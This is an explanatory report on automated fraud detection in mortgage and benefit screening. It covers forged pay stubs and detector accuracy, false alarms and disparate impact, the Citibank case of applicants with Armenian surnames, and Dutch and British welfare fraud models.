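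Genuine pay stubs can also fail these arithmetic checks. An employee who pays $200 of a $2,500 paycheck toward health insurance before tax normally owes Social Security tax on only $2,300, and some public school teachers do not pay the tax at all. After a raise in May, year-to-date pay no longer equals current pay multiplied by the number of pay periods. The software needs rules for such cases. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to have language models write plausibility rules for a document verification system.

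Software can check that each balance on a bank statement equals the previous one plus or minus the transaction. A forger who adds $1,000 to one deposit has to raise every later balance too, including those on the next month's statement.

The software can also inspect the PDF file itself. A PDF usually records which program made it and when, and some editors add changes to the end of the file without erasing the old version. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, 2026) examines a falsified French medical certificate that displayed the name "Dr POC" but still contained "Dr MILENKOVIC" in its stored text. The waiter's stub might also still contain the $1,500, or have a modification date long after payday.

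File evidence shows that somebody processed a document, but not why. An honest applicant may have merged four stubs into one file or removed a password. Millet and colleagues' program gave the forged certificate a risk score of 54% and an unmodified letter 33%, mainly because the letter lacked a block of metadata that many legitimate programs never write. A forger can also destroy the evidence by printing the altered stub and scanning it.

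Another check compares the document with genuine ones from the same issuer. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns which fonts, PDF software and number of revisions are normal for an issuer. It scores how far a document departs from that norm on a scale of 0 to 100 and flags anything above 49. In a test on synthetic French sick-leave certificates, it caught all 300 simple forgeries and flagged none of the 60 genuine certificates. But it missed all 60 forgeries in which the forger had reused the document's own font and restored the original metadata.

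Without the issuer's reference documents, the program relied on general rules and gave every certificate, genuine or forged, the same score of 49.5. Its perfect results with those documents are weak evidence that it would catch real forgeries, because the same team designed both the forgeries and the detector. The difference between the two results is more informative. A large payroll company issues millions of similar stubs, so a vendor can learn what they look like, but the vendor may never have seen one from the waiter's restaurant.

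Neural networks examine the picture instead of the file, which makes them useful for scans and photographs. Engineers train them on images with known alterations to mark areas whose noise, texture or compression does not match the rest of the page. If the waiter had photographed the altered stub, the network might mark the area around "$2,500.00". It would not show the original number, and it might also mark a coffee stain.

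Finally, software can compare documents with each other. The altered stub shows net pay of $2,296.25, but the waiter's bank statement shows a deposit of $1,296.25. Comparisons across applications can find another employee of the same restaurant whose stub has a different layout, or cases like the 20 employers Seguin described that shared one pay stub format. These comparisons can also mislead because, as Ren and colleagues point out, honest people have several accounts and change addresses, and banks hide account numbers in different ways.

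A more skilled forger can defeat most of these checks, and a forger with a friend in business can defeat nearly all of them:

| Check | Two numbers changed | Every related number changed, traces removed | Genuine stub for a sham job at a friend's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| File history | Probably catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fonts and layout | Catches it if the font changed | Misses it | Misses it |
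| Neural network | May catch it | May catch it | Nothing to find |
| Bank statement | Catches it | Catches it unless the waiter forges that too | Misses it if the friend really pays |
| Payroll record | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |

The scheme in the last column involves no forged document. The *State of Multifamily Report* (2024) by Snappt, which sells fraud detection to apartment landlords, describes a related scheme in which applicants use a real pay stub. The identity swaps in Ren and colleagues' experiment would also pass the arithmetic check, since the amounts were genuine.

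### Getting the records from the source

Lenders can also guard against edited PDFs by relying less on documents from the applicant. With the applicant's permission, a lender can look up recent paychecks in a payroll database such as Equifax's The Work Number, read transactions directly from the bank through a data service, or request a tax transcript from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

Records obtained directly from the employer, bank or tax agency are much stronger evidence than a clean-looking PDF, but they show only what the employer, bank or taxpayer recorded. A sham job could appear in the payroll database too. Last year's tax transcript might expose it by showing a much lower income, though an honest applicant's income can also jump after a job change. Source records can also make an honest applicant look dishonest, for instance if the employer still lists them under the surname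 they used before marriage.

Checking income and savings directly against payroll databases, tax returns and bank records works worst for people whose finances are hard to document, such as a house cleaner with 15 private clients. Payroll databases do not cover self-employed people and may miss small employers. Tax returns cover past years and show income after business expenses, and US data services may not connect to foreign banks. Black and Hispanic households are several times as likely as white households to have no bank account, although few people without one apply for a mortgage.

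Source records therefore reduce the number of wrongful document flags but concentrate them among applicants whose records are hard to get. In the previous section's example, a tool with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flagged 495 of a lender's 10,000 applicants. Suppose the lender instead verifies 7,000 of them at the source, and 90 of the 100 fraudsters are among the 3,000 who submit documents. A document checker with the same false positive rate then wrongly flags about 146 of those 3,000.

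### Tests on forged and AI-made documents

The published tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover receipts, forms and photographed pages, not American pay stubs. They cover research programs and general-purpose AI models, not the commercial checkers that lenders buy. Scam.ai staff helped write several of them, and the company has an interest in showing that free tools fail.

The cheapest way to forge a document today is to have an AI image editor change one number. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this to 4,061 images of receipts and forms in *AIForge-Doc*, at about one cent per edit. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random forgery a higher score than a random genuine document. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

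TruFor, a general program for finding altered images, scored 0.751 and misjudged about 27% of the images even at the best threshold. DocTamper, which its developers trained on documents altered with older editing methods, scored 0.98 on that kind of forgery but only 0.563 on the AI edits. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.509, barely better than guessing. Current models would probably be better at both forging and detecting.

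Older editing methods copy or paste pixels, which can leave seams. An AI editor generates new pixels that match their surroundings, so a detector trained to find seams has little to detect.

Even with older kinds of forgery, detectors often fail outside the data they learned from. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors, without adjusting them, on eight collections of altered documents and identity cards. Many detectors ranked altered pixels above untouched ones fairly well, but they marked almost none of the altered areas correctly at the standard threshold. That threshold came from photographs in which forgers had altered 10–30% of the image, whereas a forger who changes a salary may alter less than 1% of the page. Resetting the threshold with ten sample documents closed 39–55% of the gap to the best achievable result in the cases tried. A lender that buys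 a detector should at least tune it on its own documents. The test scored only altered images, so it did not measure how often detectors wrongly flag genuine documents.

In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), a Chinese team that included Baidu staff, had several AI models regenerate 545 photographs of real documents. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine documents. At that setting, the best detector caught 59% of the AI-made versions. It caught 73% when the team repeated the test with ordinary photographs.

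A 5% false positive rate per document leads to a higher rate per applicant, because each applicant submits many documents. If an honest applicant submits ten and the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that the software flags at least one. In practice the errors would cluster, because the same phone or employer produces several of the documents. Fewer honest applicants would then be flagged, but some of them would have several documents flagged.

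Documents that AI makes from scratch have a different weakness. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 935 AI-made receipts and 300 real ones. The main sign of forgery was bad arithmetic, because the image generator drew plausible digits without adding them up. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 2.3% of the real receipts. Grok 4 caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged 90.3% of the real receipts, and LLaMA 4 Scout rarely flagged a real receipt but missed 89% of the fakes. A lender that buys "AI-powered" detection without asking which model it uses, and how it performs on genuine documents, could get error rates as different as these.

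There are also reasons to expect detection to improve. Fu and colleagues found that training on documents partly closed the gap they had measured, and *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) offers a far larger training set, including AI-altered photographs of documents. *DocShield* (2026) reports that its detector scored 79.8% on unfamiliar images of signs and other text, against 56.4% for GPT-4o, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Some documents are also hard to forge. Vinogradov's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that public image generators imitate the surface of an identity document but not its structural details, though changing one number on a genuine pay stub is much easier.

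Vendors' own figures are less useful. Snappt (2022) reported that 121,876 of the first million rental documents it scanned, or about 12%, were fraudulently altered. Its case study *Catalyst Housing Group achieves rapid, accurate tenant screening and fraud prevention* gives a figure of 26% for applications at one California apartment complex. Both figures are for renters, not mortgage applicants. Like Cotality's index, they also depend on the accuracy of the method used to flag suspected fraud. If Snappt's software had caught every forgery but also wrongly flagged 5% of genuine documents, about 46,000 of the 121,876 would have been genuine.

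### Why genuine documents trigger alarms

No published study appears to have measured whether false alarms on documents affect one racial, ethnic or age group more often than others. Differences are plausible, for reasons that depend on what caused the alarm.

Scanning removes the file's history and adds noise. *Scanned documents forensics* (2025) explains that detectors that look for unusual noise can falsely flag textured areas or backgrounds that the scanner has turned pure white. Older applicants may be more likely to have paper statements and scan them. If so, the false alarms could raise an age discrimination question under ECOA, even though the tests do not record anyone's age.

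Phone photographs can have shadows and blur, and a messaging app may compress a picture again each time someone sends it. *DocQT* (2026), a study of insurance documents, attributes much of existing detectors' weakness to training data with too little variety in compression. *ADCD-Net* (2025) also found that existing detectors lacked robustness, and proposed a more robust one. *DocQT* notes that highlighting a salary before sending the photograph can also count as an alteration. Americans who depend on a phone for internet access are disproportionately low-income, Black or Hispanic, so they could face more of these errors. Fu and colleagues tested photographs of books, receipts and tickets, so their results don't show whether this happens.

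Home-made stubs are probably the most serious problem for mortgages. A restaurant owner with six employees may type each stub into a template from the internet, rounding the taxes and changing the font every few months. The *Fraud Forensics Guide* (2025), a vendor's publication, describes fraudsters who buy a template or fillable PDF and enter an invented employer or salary, so an honest employer's stub and a fake one could come from the same template. Immigrants who work for small family businesses would be especially exposed to false flags, but no test has compared home-made stubs from different groups. El Jakani and colleagues' two issuers were synthetic, and all the documents in Ren and colleagues' study came from one person.

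Foreign documents may use a decimal comma, put the day before the month or include an extra month's salary in December. A vendor is also less likely to have reference copies from a bank in Lagos than from one in Chicago. Translations are even harder to verify, because a translator has retyped them and the file correctly shows that it did not come from the bank. Wu and colleagues' collection covers nine languages, but their headline figures combine them all, so it is unclear whether some languages produce more false alarms than others.

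### Whether an "applicant-blind" tool can discriminate

Defenders of document checkers can argue that the software cannot discriminate because it receives only a document, not the applicant's race. This is true in the narrow sense that a program that checks only tax arithmetic treats identical pay stubs identically, which is fairer than an underwriter who distrusts Nigerians and may examine their stubs more harshly.

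A pay stub contains a name, an address and an employer, and a neural network that processes the whole page could learn to associate any of them with forgery. A vendor could reduce this risk by hiding those fields from the network, but the network would then miss forgeries in them.

Even a simple font rule can flag a genuine pay stub because of the employee's name. Suppose a payroll program's usual font lacks the letter "ễ", so the program prints the surname Nguyễn in a substitute font. If no one in the reference documents had such a name, El Jakani and colleagues' rules would treat the font as foreign and give the stub a score of 58.5, above the threshold of 49. The substitute font would also be in the name field, which someone using a stolen stub would have edited. The vendor could easily fix this by adding stubs with Vietnamese names to the reference set, but it is less likely to think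 of doing so if it believes its software cannot discriminate.

The software can also produce unequal results without using any name. In an invented example, a checker wrongly flags 1% of stubs from large payroll companies and 12% of home-made ones. If 10% of white applicants and 25% of Hispanic applicants have home-made stubs, it wrongly flags 2.1% of honest white applicants and about 3.8% of honest Hispanic ones. A gap like this could support a disparate impact claim. Phoning the employer before treating a home-made stub as suspicious might be a less discriminatory alternative.

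The argument also applies to fewer products than it used to. Snappt, whose *Document Fraud Detection* page advertises "Fair Housing-Compliance", now says it verifies "identity, income, and intent" and is not just a document tool. To judge intent, it needs information about the applicant.

A mortgage lender could fairly easily measure whether the checker raises more false alarms for some groups than others, because federal rules already require it to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and age. It could take applicants whose income a payroll database has confirmed, run their uploaded stubs through the checker and compare the flag rates between groups. Nearly every flag in that sample would be a false alarm. The lender would also need to include applicants outside the database, verifying their stubs by phoning their employers or checking tax records, because they submit most of the home-made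 stubs.

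## Citibank and applicants with Armenian surnames

From 2015 to 2021, Citibank employees treated store credit card applicants with Armenian surnames as likely fraudsters. The employees made these judgments without a model. But ECOA covers mortgages as well as credit cards, and fraud models learn from records of human decisions, so the case gives a fairly concrete idea of what a model could learn from a prejudiced lender.

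Most of the public evidence comes from the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), a settlement that Citibank accepted without admitting or denying the findings. No court tested those findings, but the order quotes employees' messages that are hard to explain away.

### How reviewers treated the applicants

The unit involved, Citi Retail Services, handled cards for chains such as Home Depot and Best Buy. Employees decided some applications by hand, for reasons not given in the order. Reviewers looked for last names ending in -ian or -yan, especially if the address was in or near Glendale, a city just north of Los Angeles. About 35% of Glendale's residents are Armenian, according to census estimates in Mount Saint Mary's University's *Glendale's Armenian Women*. Reviewers expected these applicants to "bust out", meaning to run up a large balance and then leave the country or otherwise not pay. Some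 employees called them "Armenian bad guys".

The CFPB found that when someone in Glendale with an Armenian surname applied for a store card, a Citibank reviewer might deny the application or offer worse terms. The reviewer might also demand proof of income or assets, put a hold on the account, or refer the applicant to a fraud unit, which could cut the credit limit or freeze or close the account.

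Approving Petrosyan could also hurt the reviewer. The bank took "corrective action" against employees who failed to spot and deny such applicants, which could affect their performance rating, pay and authority to approve future applications. The order mentions no penalty for denying an honest applicant. Even a reviewer with no prejudice against Armenians therefore had a reason to deny them.

The CFPB also ran regressions, which compare applicants who are alike in other recorded ways. Among manually reviewed applications, it found that reviewers denied people with surnames ending in -ian or -yan more often than similar applicants, especially if they lived in or around Glendale. The gap was statistically significant, but the order does not give its size or list the factors that the CFPB held constant.

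Supervisors and trainers told employees not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, but some did anyway. In 2016 a reviewer who wanted to decline an application over "YAN" asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague sent several, and one second later the reviewer replied that the application was "declined due to possible credit abuse". In 2018 an employee emailed a group manager and others to ask how to document denials, because the bank could not tell customers that it had denied them for living in Glendale.

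The false reasons were a separate violation of ECOA, and they made the discrimination hard to discover. Someone accused of credit abuse might check their credit report, find nothing wrong and have no reason to suspect that their surname was the cause. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call* states that applicants who got these false reasons could fully meet the bank's criteria for approval.

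Citibank agreed to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million in redress. The redress was only for people denied a card, and it excluded anyone who had committed documented fraud against the bank. An applicant who got a card after three weeks of extra paperwork would have received nothing, even though the CFPB treated the extra scrutiny as part of the discrimination. The same delay on a mortgage could make the applicant lose the house they were trying to buy.

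### The fraud ring in Citi's defense

Citi told Banking Dive, a trade publication, in 2023 that a small number of employees had got around its fraud procedures while "trying to thwart a well-documented Armenian fraud ring" in parts of California. It apologized to anyone those employees had evaluated unfairly and said that basing credit decisions on national origin was unacceptable. But when a customer sued, its lawyers denied that the bank had trained employees to reject Armenians and argued that its actions had "race-neutral" business reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Citibank denies discriminating against Armenian customers* (2024).

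Armenian fraud rings did exist around Glendale. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Armenian Power Organized Crime Group Targeted in Federal Indictments* (2011) reports that federal and state prosecutors charged 99 people linked to a group called Armenian Power, which the FBI said had over 200 members. The financial charges mostly concerned stolen card data, forged checks and taking over other people's accounts, not false credit applications. The office's *Glendale Man Sentenced to 7 Years in Federal Prison* describes a case closer to what Citibank's reviewers feared, in which a man's bust-out schemes cost more than 20 banks nearly $5 million. Much of the spending took place between 2014 and 2017, when the reviewers were looking for this kind of fraud.

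A surname is a poor way to identify the culprits. Glendale had about 69,600 Armenian residents in 2017–21. If all 200 members of Armenian Power had lived there, they would have been about 0.3% of that population. The Los Angeles Times article *Armenian Power crackdown continues* reports that only 19 of the 70 people charged in the larger federal indictment lived in Glendale, so the real share was probably much lower.

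Citi could fairly reply that applications matter more than residents, because one fraudster may apply for dozens of cards. Suppose that 200 fraudsters filed 20 applications each while Glendale's honest Armenians filed 20,000 in total. One in six Armenian applications would then be fraudulent, which is a very high rate, but five in six would still be honest. Fraudsters could also evade the rule more easily than honest people, because someone who invents a borrower can choose the surname. The Glendale man and his partners sometimes applied in their real names and sometimes with synthetic identities.

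Citi's conduct would have been unlawful even if surnames had predicted fraud well. It was disparate treatment, and ECOA makes no exception for evidence that people of one ancestry commit more fraud. If it did, the law would protect only groups whose reputation for fraud was statistically undeserved. Lenders could test stereotypes to see which were accurate, and an applicant named Petrosyan could be penalized for fraud committed by strangers with similar surnames.

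The ban leaves lenders many other ways to fight fraud rings. They can flag names, phone numbers and addresses from earlier frauds. In the Glendale scheme, the fraudsters made card payments from accounts with too little money to cover them, which restored their credit limits and let them spend again. Waiting for large payments to clear before restoring the limit would have made this much harder for anyone who tried it, whatever their name.

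### The early end of the order

The order was due to last until November 2028, but the CFPB ended it on October 16, 2025. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) states that Citibank had met "certain obligations", including the penalty and the redress, and waives any alleged noncompliance. One requirement that ended was to analyze manual credit decisions for signs of discrimination at least once a year.

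In *Letter to CFPB on Citi Discrimination* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), eight members of Congress asked for an explanation and asked what Citi had changed in its "algorithmic screening for names associated with various ethnicities". The consent order, however, describes only manual review.

Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, replied in May 2026 that the case involved "rogue conduct by a few underwriters at one location", according to Banking Dive. He wrote that Citi fired the employees as soon as it learned of the problem from a CFPB demand in July 2020, and that it had promised to continue monitoring. He called the penalty "draconian". The bank had sent redress checks to 573 people, and the 447 who cashed them received about $1.37 million in total, or roughly $3,065 each.

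Parts of Vought's account are hard to reconcile with the order. An employee had emailed a group manager about the Glendale denials in 2018, two years before Vought says Citi found out. Trainers and supervisors also took part, and employees' pay could depend on compliance. A few rogue underwriters could not have arranged that, though it could all have happened at one office. Vought also wrote that the effect "was not even detectable in any statistical analysis", which contradicts the CFPB's own finding of a statistically significant gap. He may have meant all of Citi's card applications, among which a few hundred denials could easily go undetected, while the order covered only those that employees reviewed by hand. The messages show discrimination whether or not the regressions do, but the statistical disagreement can't be settled without the underlying figures.

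Vought had a better point about the redress. According to the letter, more than 100 of the 573 recipients were not Armenian, including people named "Christian" and "Bryan". If this is right, the government read too much into surname endings when it identified victims, much as the reviewers had.

Private lawsuits continued after the order ended. *Trump administration terminates Citibank consent order prohibiting Armenian American discrimination* (Darmiento, October 2025) reports that hundreds of customers have sued, some because the bank closed accounts they had held for years. A federal judge had already sent one proposed class action to arbitration, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge approves arbitration in Citibank Armenian bias case* (2024). Other banks may have the same problem. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. investigating banking discrimination complaints against Armenians* (2025)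 reports that the city's civil rights department was looking into complaints of sudden and unexplained account closures from Armenian customers of several large, unnamed banks.

### What a model would learn from these decisions

Suppose a lender trains a fraud model on decisions like Citibank's, using the reason the reviewer recorded, such as "possible credit abuse", as the label. An engineer deletes the surname column to prevent discrimination but keeps each applicant's address, bank and employer.

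The label is already corrupt because it is based on an underwriter's suspicion, as explained earlier. The cover-up makes matters worse because employees replaced the real reason with one that sounded legitimate, so nothing in the data mentions Armenians. The engineer would see a few hundred cases of apparent credit abuse, many of them in Glendale, and could reasonably conclude that Glendale had a fraud problem.

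For an invented example, take 1,000 Glendale applicants, all of them honest. Of these, 350 are Armenian, and reviewers record credit abuse for 30% of them but for only 2% of everyone else. A small local bank has 180 of the 1,000 as customers, and 162 of those customers are Armenian. The other 820 applicants use national banks. If the model simply gives each applicant the share of similar past applicants whom reviewers marked for credit abuse, the scores depend on the inputs as follows:

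| Inputs | Armenian at the local bank | Armenian at a national bank | Non-Armenian at a national bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname and city | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| City only | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| City and bank | 27.2% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

With only the city as an input, the model gives every Glendale applicant the same raised score, Armenian or not. If the lender flags scores above 10%, it flags all 1,000 of them, so removing the surname has extended the flags to the 650 who are not Armenian. It flags nobody elsewhere in California, where reviewers recorded credit abuse for 2% of applicants.

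Adding each applicant's bank lets the model recover much of the information the engineer deleted. It now flags only the 180 customers of the local bank, 90% of whom are Armenian. This would look like an improvement in an accuracy check, because the scores match the old decisions more closely. Adding the employer would let the model identify some of the remaining Armenian applicants, such as teachers at an Armenian private school.

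Deleting the surname helps the 188 Armenians who use national banks, because they drop below the threshold. An applicant like Ani Petrosyan might get the card if the applicant banks with a national chain and works for an ordinary dental practice. The people still flagged are those with the closest ties to the Armenian community, who are more likely to be recent immigrants. The effect in practice would depend on how closely addresses, banks and employers correlate with ancestry, and nobody has published a test of this on Citibank's data.

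The lender could also delete the bank and employer fields, but the labels would still be wrong. It would do better to discard the reviewers' decisions and train on what happened after approval, such as whether the account holder ran up a balance and never paid. Those records would be flawed too, because reviewers would have approved too few honest Armenians, so fraudsters would make up too large a share of the approved Armenian accounts. The fraud unit's freezes could also make good customers look like bad ones.

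A mortgage lender testing such a model could easily miss the problem, because the standard race and ethnicity categories have no entry for Armenians, whom the census counts as white. If most of the other white applicants lived outside Glendale, the high scores of a few hundred Armenians would barely change the average for white borrowers. The lender would therefore need to keep surnames for testing even after removing them from the model. It would also need to match them against a list of Armenian names, since the endings "-ian" and "-yan" alone would also match surnames such as Christian and Bryan.

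## Bias found in government benefit fraud models

The Glendale fraud model in the previous section was invented because no lender appears to have published how often its fraud tool wrongly flags each group. Governments have released more about the models they use to screen public benefits, often because journalists or campaigners demanded the records. The best-documented cases are three Dutch systems and a British one. The British system is fairly close to mortgage screening, since it checks requests for money that the claimant must repay.

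### The Dutch childcare benefit model

For years, the Dutch tax administration used a model to flag childcare benefit applications that looked risky. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator called this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

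Dutch officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organizations. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into debt or poverty, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

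The 35,000 figure counts all wrongful accusations, whether or not the model prompted them, so it is not the model's false positive rate. It also doesn't show how many of these parents would have avoided suspicion if the model had ignored citizenship. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, one of the three organizations, gives the algorithm "a leading role". Much of the later harm came from the rules, under which a small paperwork error could oblige a family to repay the entire benefit.

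### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a model to rank people on welfare and choose whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, reconstructed the scores in 2023. People who spoke little Dutch got higher scores, and people who seemed shy to their social worker could too, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Lighthouse Reports says that clothing also affected the ranking and that the model targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

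Some of these inputs were a caseworker's impressions of a person, so a caseworker's prejudice could affect the score even if every label was correct. A mortgage model that used underwriters' comments as an input would have the same weakness.

A high score could lead to an investigation and the loss of benefits, and the city did not tell people that the model had flagged them. The reconstruction is good evidence of which traits raised the score, but weaker evidence of how many honest people the city investigated, which depends on what the investigators found. Rotterdam could not have supplied that figure by group, because the city said it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city has since suspended the system.

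### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. Caseworkers already sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to use the model to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

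The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation worthy", which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the city admitted that staff applied the label subjectively. The 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, past benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and likely proxies such as postal codes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

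In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of real applications. Staff then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The nationality bias appeared even though the model did not use nationality as an input.

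Amsterdam also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which is unusual. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

The size of the model's bias depended on how one measured it. The figures below are Lighthouse Reports' for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
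| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation (the false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the burden was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants. But the measure understates the disparity among people who had done nothing wrong. Among them, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely than Dutch applicants to be flagged (third row). The two results differ because staff judged that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigation, against 47% of Dutch applicants. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could therefore be flagged by mistake, which lowered their figure in the second row.

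The last row shows the opposite disparity. A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so a defender of the model could argue that it was biased against the Dutch.

### Why the correction did not settle the matter

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias against migrants by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. The city gave more weight to people with Western nationalities whose applications had needed investigation and to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had not. It gave less weight to the other two groups. This weakened the link in the data between needing investigation and the characteristics that distinguished non-Western applicants. On the same test applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

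Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and the correction widened that gap. It also widened the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong.

If the city had cut the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants from 43.9% to the Dutch rate of 25.9% without missing anyone it had correctly flagged, wrong flags would have fallen to about 10% of all non-Dutch applicants, while correct flags stayed at about 35%. Only 23% of flags on non-Dutch applicants would then have been mistakes, against 40% of flags on Dutch ones. An imperfect model could equalize both the false positive rate and the share of flags that were mistakes only by catching a smaller share of the problem applications from non-Dutch applicants, among whom they were more common.

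A city could reasonably decide that protecting migrants who had done nothing wrong matters more than equal accuracy among flagged people. But each group's true rate of error was also in doubt, because the estimates came from staff whose own judgments had shown bias.

The city then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators while finding errors at about the same rate as the caseworkers had. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

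Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled as needing investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on so many problem cases tends to overestimate the risk of ordinary ones. Raising the threshold would have prevented the extra investigations, but it might not have fixed the reversed bias, which is harder to explain. The city may have tuned its correction too closely to the 2021–22 applicants, or the investigators in the pilot may have judged cases differently. Some of the gap could also be due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

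Outside checks were also limited because data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records. The city instead ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, the results did not match exactly, though the substance was the same.

Some critics had objected to the project regardless of its error rates. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates told the city that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Their objection is partly about the base rate problem, but it is also a claim about rights, which reweighting could not address.

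### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. Since May 2022 the department has used a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's release *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

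The public knows little about how the model works. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, describes the inputs only as "claim characteristics" and the label as the outcomes of past advances. DWP withholds the details, saying they could help fraudsters.

A flagged request goes to an employee, who may ask for more evidence and then approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or know that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk, which makes it harder for employees to assume that every case is suspicious. The median flagged request that an employee approved took one day longer to pay than an unflagged one. Claimants can appeal a refusal or apply again.

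DWP argues that the model spares most people any check. The department used to require every claimant to attend an interview before receiving an advance.

Campaigners had to push for evidence of bias. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis that DWP released to the charity Public Law Project found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that a parliamentary committee criticized the department for doing too little to understand the effects, and that DWP promised to publish its analysis.

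DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July, is the fuller analysis and covers advances from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged each group with how often employees then declined the request. DWP counts a flag as correct if the request was declined. The analysis compares other age groups with people aged 35–44, other nationals with UK nationals, couples with single claimants, and people who reported an illness with those who reported none.

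DWP published only ratios, so the last column of the table is an illustration. It assumes that the model flagged 1% of requests in each comparison group and that 20% of those flags were correct, which leaves 80 wrong flags per 10,000 requests. The 20% is a guess based on DWP's estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £800 million it advances (7.5%) and that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random checks would.

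| Group | Flagged, relative to comparison group | Flag correct, relative to comparison group | Wrong flags per 10,000 requests (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 127 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 85 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 112 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 248 |
| Not a UK national | 2.27 | 0.97 | 183 |
| In a couple | 0.83 | 0.24 | 79 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 33 |

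The clearest problem is age. The model flagged people aged 55–65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35–44, and its flags for the older group were correct only a little more than half as often. The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the requests and few people that old can claim the benefit, so DWP advises caution with that figure.

Employees declined flagged requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, so a flag was about as likely to be correct for either group. But the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so it also wrongly flagged them at least 2.27 times as often. As in Amsterdam, the model looks fair if one counts only the people it flagged, but unfair if one counts everyone who applied.

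DWP called a result "good" when the two ratios moved in the same direction, which is a weak test. Couples passed because both of their ratios were below 1. But flags on couples were correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single people, so by the reasoning DWP applied to older claimants, the model flagged couples too often. People aged 16–24 also passed, although in the illustration they received about 60% more wrong flags than people aged 35–44.

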